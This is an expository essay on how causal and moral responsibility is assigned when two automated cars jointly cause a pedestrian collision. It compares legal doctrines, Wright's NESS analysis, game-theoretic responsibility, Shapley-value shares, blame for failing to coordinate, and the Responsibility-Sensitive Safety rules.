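Which deadline comes first depends on speed. A's deadline is $0.2 + v/14$ seconds before impact, where $v$ is its speed in metres per second, so it gets earlier as A goes faster. B's deadline stays the same because only its speed relative to A matters. At 120 km/h, A would have to brake about 2.6 seconds before impact and would lose its chance before B did.

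In the (swerve, hold) case at 50 km/h with working brakes, A relies on swerving and never brakes, while B never slows. One answer is that both remain causes, because the but-for test does not depend on when a car could have acted. If B had begun to slow 2.5 seconds before impact, A's swerve would have succeeded. If A had braked 1.5 seconds before impact, it would have stopped. The statement about B is still true even though A had a later chance to act.

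### The last clear chance

The legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" instead places the loss on the party who had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. Later courts developed it from the English case of *Davies v Mann* (1842), in which a wagon ran over a donkey whose owner had left it on a public road with its forefeet tied. At the time, claimants whose own carelessness had contributed to their loss usually recovered nothing. The court nevertheless allowed the owner to recover, because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care.

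The doctrine concerned a careless victim and a careless defendant, so it applies only by analogy to two cars that endanger a third party. It would select A at 50 km/h, because A had 1.1 seconds in which it alone could have prevented the collision, and B at 120 km/h.

This has some merit. By the time B could no longer prevent the collision, A could detect that there was no gap, and it still had time to brake. That is a reason to think A's conduct was worse, but it doesn't show that B's conduct made no difference.

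The doctrine also favors a car that loses its options early. If B could slow at only 1 m/s², it would need 4 seconds to open the gap. Its chance to prevent the collision would end even further ahead of A's, which would strengthen B's case even though B was less able to help. At higher speeds, where the deadlines are close together, a small error in the estimated braking rate could shift all the responsibility from one car to the other.

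### The first failure that cannot be undone

With failed brakes, the last clear chance cannot select A at (keep on, hold). Both cars were needed to prevent the collision, so A could no longer prevent it once B's deadline had passed. Richard Wright, who proposed the NESS test, argues in *Causation (Contribution) and the 'No Worse Off' Limitation on Liability* (2022) that when a process that would have prevented harm fails, the analysis should focus on the point at which it irretrievably failed. In his view, the first omission that makes the failure irretrievable is a cause of the harm. Later omissions are not causes because, as he writes in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case* (2025), "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process."

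On the street, the process consists of B opening a gap and A moving into it. It failed for good 2.3 seconds before impact, when it became too late for B to open the gap. B's holding is therefore a cause, and A's failure to swerve is not, whereas the NESS test in the simple model counts both. This result does not require A to have reacted to B, since A could have been set to keep going from the start.

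Wright's rule does not clear A if A's brakes work, because braking was a separate way to save the pedestrian and would have worked even though B held. The rule also does not single out either car if both commit at the same instant, as in the original case, because neither failure comes first.

### The Saunders brakes

Wright developed his view of such cases around an accident in Birmingham, Alabama. A rental company rented a car to Bertie Green, who hit a woman named Adams. She sued the company, alleging that the car's brakes were defective. Legal writers commonly report that the brakes were defective but that Green never tried to use them. On that account, the court applied the but-for test to an overdetermined harm and excused the company because the injury would have happened even if the brakes had worked.

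In the actual case, *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), the Supreme Court of Alabama held that a company renting out cars for use on public roads owes other road users reasonable care in inspecting them. But the evidence about whether the car's brakes were defective was in "irreconcilable conflict". Some of it suggested that the brakes had nothing to do with the accident, and that Green had crossed a crowded junction at high speed without trying to use them. The trial judge had refused the company's request to give the jury two instructions that fitted this version of events. The Supreme Court found that both instructions stated the law correctly, reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

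The court therefore never decided what follows if the brakes were defective and the driver also failed to use them. Wright acknowledged in August 2025 that he and others had described the case incorrectly. In his correction, he writes that the court found too little evidence to prove that the brakes were defective. This is more accurate, but it omits the refused instructions, which were the reason the court reversed.

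The misreported version is still a useful hypothetical because it has the same structure as the street with failed brakes. The pedestrian would have been safe only if the company had repaired the brakes and the driver had applied them, just as safety on the street required B to yield and A to swerve. Wright now says that the defective brakes would be a cause here and the driver's failure to use them would not. He contrasts this with a 2025 Florida verdict against both Tesla and a driver, where he thinks the failures contributed at the same time.

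Wright earlier held the opposite view, arguing in 2011 that the driver was the sole cause, as Enno Fischer recounts in *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*. Wright's reason was that braking begins with a foot on the pedal, and the condition of the brakes matters only at a later stage, which was never reached. The earlier view depends on the order of steps within the braking process, while the later one depends on which failure happened first. Applied to the two cars, the earlier view makes A the cause, because A's swerve would have had to begin before B could block it. The later view makes B the cause, because B lost its chance to help before A did.

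Enno Fischer finds neither ordering convincing. Wright had supported the earlier view by comparing the driver to a fielder who catches a ball before it reaches a window, with a second fielder waiting behind. People tend to credit the first fielder with saving the window. But if a brick wall stands in place of the second fielder, the window is never in danger, and it's implausible to say the fielder saved it. The broken brakes are more like the wall, because they were certain not to work.

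The wall is also a problem for Wright's later view. It was there before anyone threw the ball, yet people wouldn't say the wall saved the window if the fielder caught the ball first. By the same reasoning, failing earlier does not make the brakes the sole cause.

Enno Fischer's own model of the usual description is symmetric. The brakes operate if the company has repaired them *and* the driver applies them, and the pedestrian is hit if they don't operate. Swapping the company and the driver leaves the equations unchanged, so any definition based only on the equations must treat the two alike.

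In an asymmetric model, the brakes "fail" only if they are defective and the driver tries to use them. The pedestrian is hit if the brakes fail in this sense or if the driver never tries to brake. The driver is then the sole cause under the Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition. Enno Fischer rejects this model, partly because it is odd to say that defective brakes fail only if someone presses the pedal.

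The equations are the same as those for the street with $Q$, under which A was the sole cause when it did not react to B. The objection is weaker for that street, since it is natural to say that B blocks A only if A tries to move over. But it is still a reason not to base the verdict on $Q$ alone.

Enno Fischer values such models because they can be used to identify what further evidence would break the symmetry. If the driver could have steered around the pedestrian, the driver would be the sole cause. Similarly, A would be the sole cause if it had a way to avoid the collision that did not depend on B. The driver may also have not braked because he had just learned that the brakes were faulty. His inaction would then be a response to the other party's failure, like that of the car that waits for a gap.

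The same consideration may explain a puzzling judgment about a missing warning. A painter throws a spray can into the rubbish without reading its label, which doesn't warn of explosions, and the can explodes when someone burns the rubbish. Most people asked thought that the manufacturer's failure to warn had priority over the painter's failure to read the label. Enno Fischer suggests that a conspicuous warning might have caught the painter's eye. If so, the painter's failure depended partly on the manufacturer's.

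In *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, David Fischer (1992) argues that when several omissions are each sufficient for the harm, courts can resolve the case satisfactorily only by reference to policy. He adds that such cases are very common and that courts often fail to recognise them. But for two automated cars, more of the relevant facts may be available than in most of his examples. When each car lost its chance to prevent the collision depends on speeds and braking rates, and whether A would have used a gap depends on its software. Those facts can show which car failed first or whether one was responding to the other, but not whether coming first makes a failure the cause.

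### Moves in order

Formal accounts of causation in sequences of actions also disagree about whether order matters. In *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, Liu and Belle (2025) consider a robot that picks up one object and then another, with the goal of holding at least one. Under an earlier account by Batusov and Soutchanski, only the first pick-up is the cause, since the goal was met from then on. Under Liu and Belle's definition, the two pick-ups together are the cause, because the second would have met the goal without the first. They accept that some readers will find this counterintuitive.

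To apply these accounts to the cars, we can take the outcome to be that no safe course remains. If the brakes have failed, the loss of either car's chance is enough for this outcome, and B loses its chance first. B's loss is therefore the only cause under the older account, as it is under Wright's, whereas both losses are causes under Liu and Belle's. If the brakes work, a safe course remains until both cars have lost their chances, so both losses are causes under both the older account and Liu and Belle's.

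Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, studies agents who move in turn and can see the earlier moves. An agent is *counterfactually* responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This is the guarantee test applied at every turn. An agent that moves second can meet the test more easily, because its strategy has to work only against what can still happen.

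Shi also uses clemency as an example, but in Montana, where the board decided before the governor. If the board recommends release and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible for the prisoner staying in prison, and the board is not, because it could not have made the governor agree. If the governor had to decide first, their positions would be reversed.

Shi also considers which agent removed the last possibility of a different outcome. Exactly one agent does this for any outcome that was not inevitable from the start. The table applies both ideas to the two cars, assuming each makes one move that the other can see. "Guarantee" lists the cars that could have ensured safety at some point, and "last way out" gives the car whose move made the collision certain.

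| A's brakes | What happened | B first: guarantee | B first: last way out | A first: guarantee | A first: last way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (swerve, hold) | A | A | A and B | B |
| work | (keep on, hold) | A | A | A | A |
| work | (keep on, yield) | A | A | A | A |
| failed | (swerve, hold) | neither | B | B | B |
| failed | (keep on, hold) | neither | B | neither | A |
| failed | (keep on, yield) | A | A | neither | A |

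At 50 km/h, B is in effect the first to move, because it loses its chance to prevent the collision first. If the brakes work, the car whose failure makes the collision unavoidable is then always A, which matches the last clear chance rule. If the brakes have failed and B holds, it is B, which matches Wright's rule. Both rules select the car whose failure made the collision unavoidable, although the first favours the later failure and the second the earlier. When either car could have prevented the harm, that car is the last to fail, and when prevention needed both, it is the first.

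The order matters most at (swerve, hold) with working brakes, where the car that acts second removes the last chance to avoid the collision. If A has already swerved when B chooses to hold, B can detect that A needs the gap, and yielding would certainly save the pedestrian. B's operator can then no longer argue that B lacked information about what A would do.

Shi holds an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent removed the last chance of avoiding it, could have ensured it from the start, and kept that power throughout. A doctor who leaves a patient in danger of death untreated for six days, then gives a certain cure on the seventh, removes the last chance of death but deserves little credit for the recovery, because the patient could have died at any time before then. Requiring the power to ensure the outcome changes only one verdict in the table. If the brakes work and A swerves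 before B holds, B removes the last chance of avoiding a collision, but B could not have ensured one from the start because A could have braked. In Shi's stricter sense, neither car is responsible for the collision, although each could have prevented it.

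## Dividing responsibility into shares

The tests described so far determine whether each car was a cause. When both are, as at (swerve, hold) with working brakes, an insurer or a safety engineer may also want to know how much responsibility each car bears. Researchers have mostly quantified this with the degree of responsibility, which measures how close a car's move came to deciding the outcome, and the Shapley value, which divides a fixed total between the cars.

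### How close a move came to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposed the degree of responsibility, using the example of an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, no voter could have changed the result alone, but any one vote would have been decisive if five of the others had gone to Mr G. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes is already decisive.

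To measure this difference, one finds the smallest number $k$ of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on a given action. The action's degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or 0 if the action isn't a cause at all. Each winning vote has a degree of 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1 in the 6–5 election. "Cause" here means a cause under the original HP definition, not the 2015 version.

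At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, the collision depends on each car's move without any other variable having to change, so $k = 0$ and each car has a degree of responsibility of 1. At (keep on, hold) with failed brakes, the collision would have depended on A's move only if B had yielded, and on B's move only if A had swerved. Each case requires one change, so $k = 1$ and each car has a degree of 1/2.

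The total of these degrees varies from case to case. It is 2 in the first collision, 1 in the second, and 6 for the six winning voters in the close election. Finding that B's move was decisive therefore does not lower A's degree. For the same reason, nobody can use the degrees directly to split a bill. They do seem to capture, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility (Chockler, 2016, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*).

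The degree also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the overdetermined collision also has a variable $Q$, which is 1 only if B blocks an attempted swerve, B's holding is no longer a cause and its degree falls from 1/2 to 0. A's degree rises to 1 if the analyst may freeze $Q$ at 0 while A swerves, because nothing else then has to change. Chockler and Halpern allow analysts to exclude unreasonable suppositions, such as a perfectly accurate throw that misses. If it is also unreasonable to suppose that A swerves into an occupied lane without being blocked, A's degree returns to 1/2, but B's stays at 0.

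### Dividing a fixed total

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation. To apply it to a collision, imagine fixing the cars' actual moves one at a time. Cars whose moves are not yet fixed do whatever is best for the pedestrian. Let $v(C)$ be 1 if the moves of the cars in group $C$ make the collision certain even so, and 0 otherwise. A car's share is the amount that its move adds to $v$, averaged over every order in which the moves could be fixed. With two cars there are only two orders, so A's share is

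$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big].$$

At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, neither move alone makes the collision certain, because B could yield if A swerves and A could brake if B holds. So $v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = 0$ and $v(\{A,B\}) = 1$, and A's share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. At (keep on, hold) with failed brakes, either move alone makes the collision certain, so $v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1$. A's share is again $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. B's share is also $\tfrac{1}{2}$ in both collisions.

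Here are both measures for every harmful case:

| A's brakes | What happened | Degree: A | Degree: B | Shapley: A | Shapley: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | (swerve, hold) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| work | (keep on, hold) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| work | (keep on, yield) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| failed | (swerve, hold) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| failed | (keep on, hold) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| failed | (keep on, yield) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

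The Shapley split is the same for a collision that either car could have prevented and for one that neither could have prevented alone. The degrees differ between the two cases, but they give B a questionable 1/2 at (keep on, hold) with working brakes, because the original HP definition counts B's move as a cause there.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) sets out three conditions for dividing blame. Under efficiency, the shares add up to the blame of the whole group. Under symmetry, renaming the parties does not change anyone's share. Under strong monotonicity, if a party adds at least as much to every group's blame in one situation as in a second, its share in the first must be at least as large as in the second. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

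Efficiency and symmetry alone force an even split in both collisions, since the total is 1 and swapping the cars leaves $v$ unchanged. A division that distinguishes the collisions must therefore violate one of these conditions. Efficiency is the more doubtful. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper, who compared some group wrongs to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient is responsible for a particular portion of the flavour.

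The Shapley shares can also change with the kind of responsibility being divided. Baier and colleagues first work out which groups are responsible and then divide the result, a method that handles several kinds of responsibility. Suppose $v(C)$ is 1 when group $C$ could have guaranteed safety. At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, A's share is then 1 and B's is 0, because only A could have guaranteed safety alone. With failed brakes the split is still even. But this version has the same problem if A can only brake or swerve. The shares are then 1/2 and 1/2 again, because each car can guarantee safety alone.

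The choice of measure also affects how researchers score automated investigators. *AUDITA* uses a version of Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, adjusted for duties, as the correct answer. In tests with faults deliberately added to a chain of AI agents solving school mathematics problems, attribution by Shapley value had an error of 0.223, compared with 0.589 for a language model acting as judge. Some of the Shapley error may only reflect a difference in definition, since a correctly computed split of 1/2 and 1/2 would count as an error if the expected answer were 1 and 1.

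### Two cars on snow

So far, the result of every move has been certain. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib apply the Shapley value to the two automated cars at the snowy junction. The cars crash unless at least one stops. If car 1 brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop. For car 2, the chance is 0.6. Neither car actually brakes, so a crash is certain.

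The value of a group is now the lowest probability of a crash that the other cars could have achieved, given what the group did:

- If neither car's behaviour is fixed, the best plan is for both to brake. They crash only if both fail to stop, so $v(\varnothing) = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$.
- If car 1 does not brake, everything depends on car 2, which fails to stop with probability 0.6. So $v(\{1\}) = 0.6$.
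- If car 2 does not brake, everything depends on car 1, so $v(\{2\}) = 0.2$.
- If neither brakes, $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$.

The shares are therefore

$$\text{car 1: } \ \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.40 = 0.64,$$

$$\text{car 2: } \ \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0.12) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.6) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24.$$

The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and the method assigns no responsibility for that part.

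Both cars did the same thing, but car 1 has the larger share because its braking would have been worth more. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two chances of failing to stop, the sum for car 1 simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_1)(1 + p_2).$$

Car 1's share grows with its own chance of stopping, $1 - p_1$, and with car 2's chance of sliding, since there is more reason for car 1 to brake when car 2 is less likely to stop. If perfect tyres reduced $p_1$ to 0, car 1's share would rise to 0.8 and car 2's would fall to 0.2.

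This applies only to a car that leaves its good equipment unused, so it does not penalize having the equipment. Suppose car 1 brakes and car 2 does not. The chance of a crash is 0.2, and the same calculation gives car 1 a share of 0 and car 2 a share of 0.08. If car 1 then slides into the junction, it still has no share, because braking was the best it could do.

The shares thus divide a risk that existed before the cars reached the junction, and do not show that car 1 caused 64 per cent of the crash. If an investigator later established that car 1 would certainly have stopped on that patch of snow, $p_1$ for that occasion would be 0, and the shares would change.

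The same method covers the cases between the two versions of the street scene. At (swerve, hold), suppose A's brakes, if used, would have failed with probability $f$. Then $v(\{B\}) = f$, since A's best reply when B holds is to brake, while $v(\{A\})$ and $v(\varnothing)$ are both 0 because (swerve, yield) is safe. A's share is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - f)$ and B's is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + f)$. The split is even if the brakes are perfect, and A has 0.4 and B has 0.6 if the chance of failure is 20 per cent. As $f$ approaches 1, so does B's share, which agrees with the but-for verdict that B alone was a cause.

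### The simulated pedestrian crash

Niu and colleagues extend the Shapley approach to cars that take a series of actions. They ask whether different actions at a given step before the collision would have prevented it. Because the answer depends on what the cars do in later steps, they assume that every car behaves safely from then on.

When outcomes are certain, the calculation works as follows. Let $h_t(C)$ be 1 if the collision still happens when the cars in group $C$ switch to safe actions at step $t$, the others do what they actually did at that step, and all the cars act safely afterwards. Otherwise $h_t(C)$ is 0. With $n$ cars, the responsibility of car $i$ at step $t$ is

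$$\sum_{C \text{ without } i} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[h_t(C) - h_t(C \cup \{i\})\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if car $i$'s switch to a safe action prevents a collision that group $C$'s switch would not have prevented. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the cars in $C$ come before $i$. For two cars, this fraction is always 1/2.

Niu and colleagues rebuilt three types of crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In one, two cars are side by side and a pedestrian is standing ahead. The car that hits the pedestrian has a responsibility of 1 and the other car has 0, which means that the other car acting differently would have made no difference, whether or not the striking car also changed its action. This matches (keep on, hold) with working brakes, where the Shapley shares are also 1 and 0. It is an easy case because every test so far that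 identifies a single car would identify the one that hit the pedestrian.

The simulations divide the road into grid cells and every move succeeds, so they don't represent conditions like those at the snowy junction, where a car can choose correctly and still slide. A real planner also chooses among continuous paths, some of which might clear a pedestrian by a few centimetres.

### How later safety excuses an earlier error

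The assumption that everyone behaves safely later has a large effect when the cars lose their chances to prevent the collision at different times. In the timing example at 50 km/h, B had to start slowing at least 2.3 seconds before impact, while A could wait until 1.2 seconds before impact to brake. Suppose B never slows and A relies on swerving instead of braking.

At the last step when B could still prevent the collision, B holds its place and A drives on. By assumption, both cars act safely from the next step, so A brakes in time. The collision therefore does not happen even with the actions both cars actually took at this step, so $h_t(\varnothing) = 0$. Replacing those actions with safe ones cannot improve on that, so every bracket in the formula is 0 and neither car has any responsibility for this step.

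Now take A's last moment to brake. A does not brake, and nothing anyone does afterwards can help, so $h_t(\varnothing) = 1$. If A brakes, there is no collision, so $h_t(\{A\}) = h_t(\{A,B\}) = 0$. If only B changes its action, it is too late to open a gap, so $h_t(\{B\}) = 1$. Hence

$$\text{A: } \ \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \text{B: } \ \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0.$$

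B gets 0 at every step, although the pedestrian would have been safe if B had slowed 2.5 seconds before impact. The formula gives this result because A could still have braked, even though A didn't.

At 120 km/h the result reverses. A's chance to brake runs out first, but A's responsibility is 0, even though it hits the pedestrian, because the two cars could still have opened and used a gap. B's failure to slow then makes the collision unavoidable, so B's responsibility is 1. B's responsibility is also 1 at either speed if the brakes have failed. In each case, the car whose action removed the last chance to avoid the collision bears all the responsibility.

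Some assumption of this kind is reasonable because almost any early choice, including A's decision to take that street, could have been different in a way that kept the pedestrian safe. Assuming safe behaviour afterwards excludes choices that left plenty of time to recover. But it also excludes a failure like B's, which left only the other car to protect the pedestrian.

The shares also depend on the length of a step. If one step is long enough to contain both deadlines, the two cars effectively choose at the same time, and each has a share of 1/2 at (swerve, hold). Splitting the same few seconds into shorter steps reduces B's share to 0. An engineer who chose the step length to suit the simulator would therefore also set the shares without meaning to.

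*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) lets the analyst choose what to assume about others, with one set of Shapley values for an optimistic assumption and another for a pessimistic one. It assigns these values to the states a system can be in rather than to vehicles, but the choice of assumption also matters in this collision. If the cars are assumed to carry on as they actually did, instead of behaving safely, B saves the pedestrian by slowing 2.5 seconds before impact, because A did swerve. B's share for that step is then at least 1/2.

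Later research on driving uses "responsibility" for several quantities. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) uses data on human interactions to learn how far each party is willing to depart from its preferred behaviour to keep everyone safe. This is a share of the effort of avoiding a collision, and it exists even when no collision occurs. *CARGO* (2026) presents a method for training cooperating cars, tested on motorway merging, that counts the risk a car's behaviour adds compared with a safe reference policy. *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has AI models estimate each party's percentage of responsibility from footage taken by a vehicle involved in the accident. The percentages must add up to 100, so a model cannot report that each of two parties was fully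 decisive.

### Blame for failing to coordinate

Neither car could have prevented the overdetermined collision alone, so a measure based on what each could have achieved by itself assigns no responsibility to either. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a similar problem in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each believes that fishing less would not save the fish, and each has almost no blame. Yet the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit.

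Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with groups. They compare what happened with the alternatives that a group could have brought about by coordinating. Let $\delta$ be how much less likely the harm would have been under an alternative, and $c$ the additional cost of achieving it, including the cost of coordination. The group's blame relative to this alternative is

$$\delta \times \frac{N - \max(c, 0)}{N},$$

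where $N$ sets how much weight costs receive. The group's blame overall is the highest value for any feasible alternative, and the Shapley value then divides it among the members.

For the overdetermined collision, suppose that $N = 10$ and that agreeing on (swerve, yield) and carrying it out would have cost the cars 2 units more than their actual moves. The pair's blame is $1 \times 8/10 = 0.8$. If each car knew what the other was going to do, neither had any blame alone, so each gets 0.4. If they had no way to communicate and coordination would have cost nearly 10 units, the pair's blame is close to zero. This last result is less convincing for cars than for fishermen, because two cars that each chose their dominant move would have reached the safe combination without communicating.

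Costs can also break the even split at (swerve, hold) with working brakes. Keep $N = 10$, and suppose braking would have cost A 1 unit more than swerving, while yielding would have cost B 5 because a lorry was close behind. Assume again that each car's move is known to whoever assesses the blame. A alone has a blame of 0.9, B alone has 0.5, and the pair has 0.9, since the cheapest remedy was for A to brake. The shares are

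$$\text{A: } \ \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.5) = 0.65, \qquad \text{B: } \ \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 - 0.9) = 0.25.$$

A has the larger share because it could have saved the pedestrian more cheaply, which seems right.

The results depend on whose beliefs the calculation uses. In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. One member who voted no believed that social pressure would have been quite effective in changing votes. Based on those beliefs, the member's blame is about 0.073 out of a group total of 0.390. Another member with the same vote and costs thought pressure would be less effective. Based on this member's beliefs, the group's blame falls to 0.317 but the member's own rises to 0.079, because a single changed vote matters more when the group has few other remedies.

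The definition allows only one action per party, so it cannot represent B losing its chance to prevent the collision before A does. Friedenberg and Halpern leave sequences of actions to future work, although they suggest that their definitions could help assign blame in situations involving self-driving cars.

### Taking away another car's options

On the street, B's contribution was to remove one of A's ways out. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure this directly, with a version of the score for lost moves described earlier. A road user's safe range consists of the accelerations, in any direction, that would keep it clear of a collision, and the comparison is with the move normally expected of the other road user. For B's effect on A, the score is

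$$\frac{V_A(\text{B's expected move}) - V_A(\text{B's actual move})}{V_A(\text{B's expected move})},$$

where $V_A$ is the size of A's safe range. A very small number added to the denominator prevents division by zero, and the score cannot go above 1 or below −1. In one example, a robot making a U-turn cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's safe options, so it scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down and gives the robot 10 per cent more room, which scores −0.1.

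The street example allows only a few moves, so one can count them instead. With working brakes, A has two safe moves if B yields and one if B holds. If road users normally expect B to yield, B scores $(2 - 1)/2 = 1/2$ for holding. With failed brakes, A has one safe move if B yields and none if B holds, so the score is 1. Removing one safe move matters more when A has fewer to begin with. George and colleagues find the same pattern when they add walls and lane boundaries to their examples.

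However, if the expected move is to continue at the same speed in the same direction, B did what was expected and scores 0 in both versions. George and colleagues use steady motion as the expected move in most of their examples, and note that models of traffic or pedestrian behaviour could supply a different one. Whether B scores 0 or 1 therefore depends on a judgement about normal driving, which has to come from outside the measure.

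B's score also stays the same whatever A does. When the brakes work and yielding is the expected move, B scores 1/2 at both (swerve, hold) and (keep on, hold), although it could have prevented the collision only when A swerved. George and colleagues consider this independence an important property, and it makes sense for assessing how considerately B drove. It is less useful for explaining a particular collision, because B gets the same score whether or not A tried to use the escape route that B blocked.

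### Measuring each part against its specification

*Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) develops a measure to help a manufacturer recover the cost of a failure from the suppliers of its parts. For each part, the counterfactual is what would have happened if the part had met its specification. This avoids arguments about which alternative to consider, since "had the radar been different" always means "had the radar worked as specified".

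The calculation finds the smallest sets of parts whose repair would have prevented the failure. For each part in a set, it repairs all the others and measures how severe the remaining failure is. It averages these measurements for any part that belongs to several sets, then scales the results to add up to 1. To save time, it ignores sets larger than a chosen limit.

In one example, an emergency braking system applies a force of 326 units, where 250 or more counts as a failure. The speedometer reads 19 when its specification allows at most 15, and the radar reads 16 when its specification allows at most 14.5. Repairing both brings the force down to 239.5, but repairing only the radar leaves it about 47 units over the limit, and repairing only the speedometer leaves it 12 over. The speedometer's supplier therefore bears about 80 per cent of the liability and the radar's about 20 per cent. The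 control unit is also faulty, but its supplier bears no liability because repairing it is not part of any minimal set of repairs that would have prevented the failure.

Aryan and colleagues compared their liability measure with the Shapley value on randomly generated systems of 5 to 14 parts. The two usually agreed, but the time needed to compute the Shapley value grew exponentially with the number of parts. Speed hardly matters for two cars, so the more relevant difference is that the liability measure takes the severity of the harm into account.

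The same method applies to the two cars if we treat each car as a part and the move it should have made as its specification. Suppose that in the overdetermined collision A should have swerved and B should have yielded. If only B is corrected, A drives straight into the pedestrian at, say, 50 km/h. If only A is corrected, it tries to swerve and strikes the pedestrian a glancing blow, equivalent to an impact at 30 km/h. A's liability is $50/(50 + 30)$, or about 63 per cent, and B's is about 37 per cent. A Shapley value based only on whether there was a collision would give them half each.

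Each car's liability then depends on its specification. If B was supposed to hold its place, it has no liability, because this measure assigns none to a part that meets its specification. With working brakes at (swerve, hold), A would bear the whole amount if it was supposed to brake. But with failed brakes at (keep on, hold), correcting A's move would still leave a collision, so both cars have zero liability.

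## From cause to fault: traffic duties, knowledge and blame

At (swerve, hold) with working brakes, A's swerve and B's holding its place are both causes, and one reasonable way to divide responsibility is evenly. Many people would still call the collision A's fault, because A could have stopped while B only stayed in its lane. That judgment relies on a view of what each car was supposed to do, and perhaps also on what information each driving system had when it acted.

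### A duty towards each other road user

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) expresses such duties mathematically. Its rule set, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving, and is an exact version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot avoid neighbours that steer into it. RSS is therefore designed so that a car following it is never responsible for a crash.

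RSS starts from five rules of thumb: do not hit the car ahead, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can without causing another. The mathematical version applies to pairs of road users. A pair is in a dangerous situation once the two are too close both along the road and across it. Each then has a *proper response*, such as braking or no longer moving sideways. If they collide and one did not make its proper response, that one is responsible.

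For a car travelling at speed $v_r$ behind a road user travelling at $v_f$, the safe distance along the road is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it may accelerate during that time, $b$ is the least it must brake afterwards, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking it has to expect from the road user ahead.

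A's brakes, as before, take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it at 7 m/s². If A is travelling at 50 km/h, $a$ is 3 m/s² and the pedestrian is standing still, the distance is $2.8 + 0.1 + 15.0 = 17.9$ metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add half a metre because a standing pedestrian might start to walk. The situation becomes dangerous when A is 18.4 metres away, about 1.3 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian, and A's proper response is then to brake.

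At (swerve, hold), A is responsible because it did not brake. B and the pedestrian were never a dangerous pair, because the pedestrian was not in B's lane. B's only basic duty towards A was not to move sideways into it, and B met that duty. B is therefore not responsible, although its holding was a but-for cause. This seems fair because B would have had to start slowing at least 2.3 seconds before impact to prevent the collision, when A was still a safe distance from the pedestrian and had done nothing wrong.

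If A keeps moving sideways towards B after its response time, A breaches its own duty. B then has a further duty to take evasive action if it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give braking as an example, and braking would also open the gap. But this duty is meant to prevent A and B from hitting each other. It never arises if A abandons the swerve early enough, and it arises too late in the basic case, where both cars commit at the same moment. If B breached it, B would be responsible for a collision with A, not for the one with the pedestrian.

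The rule of thumb behind this duty, "avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another," would cover B, which could have prevented A from hitting the pedestrian. The mathematical version is narrower and covers only accidents in which the car itself would be involved.

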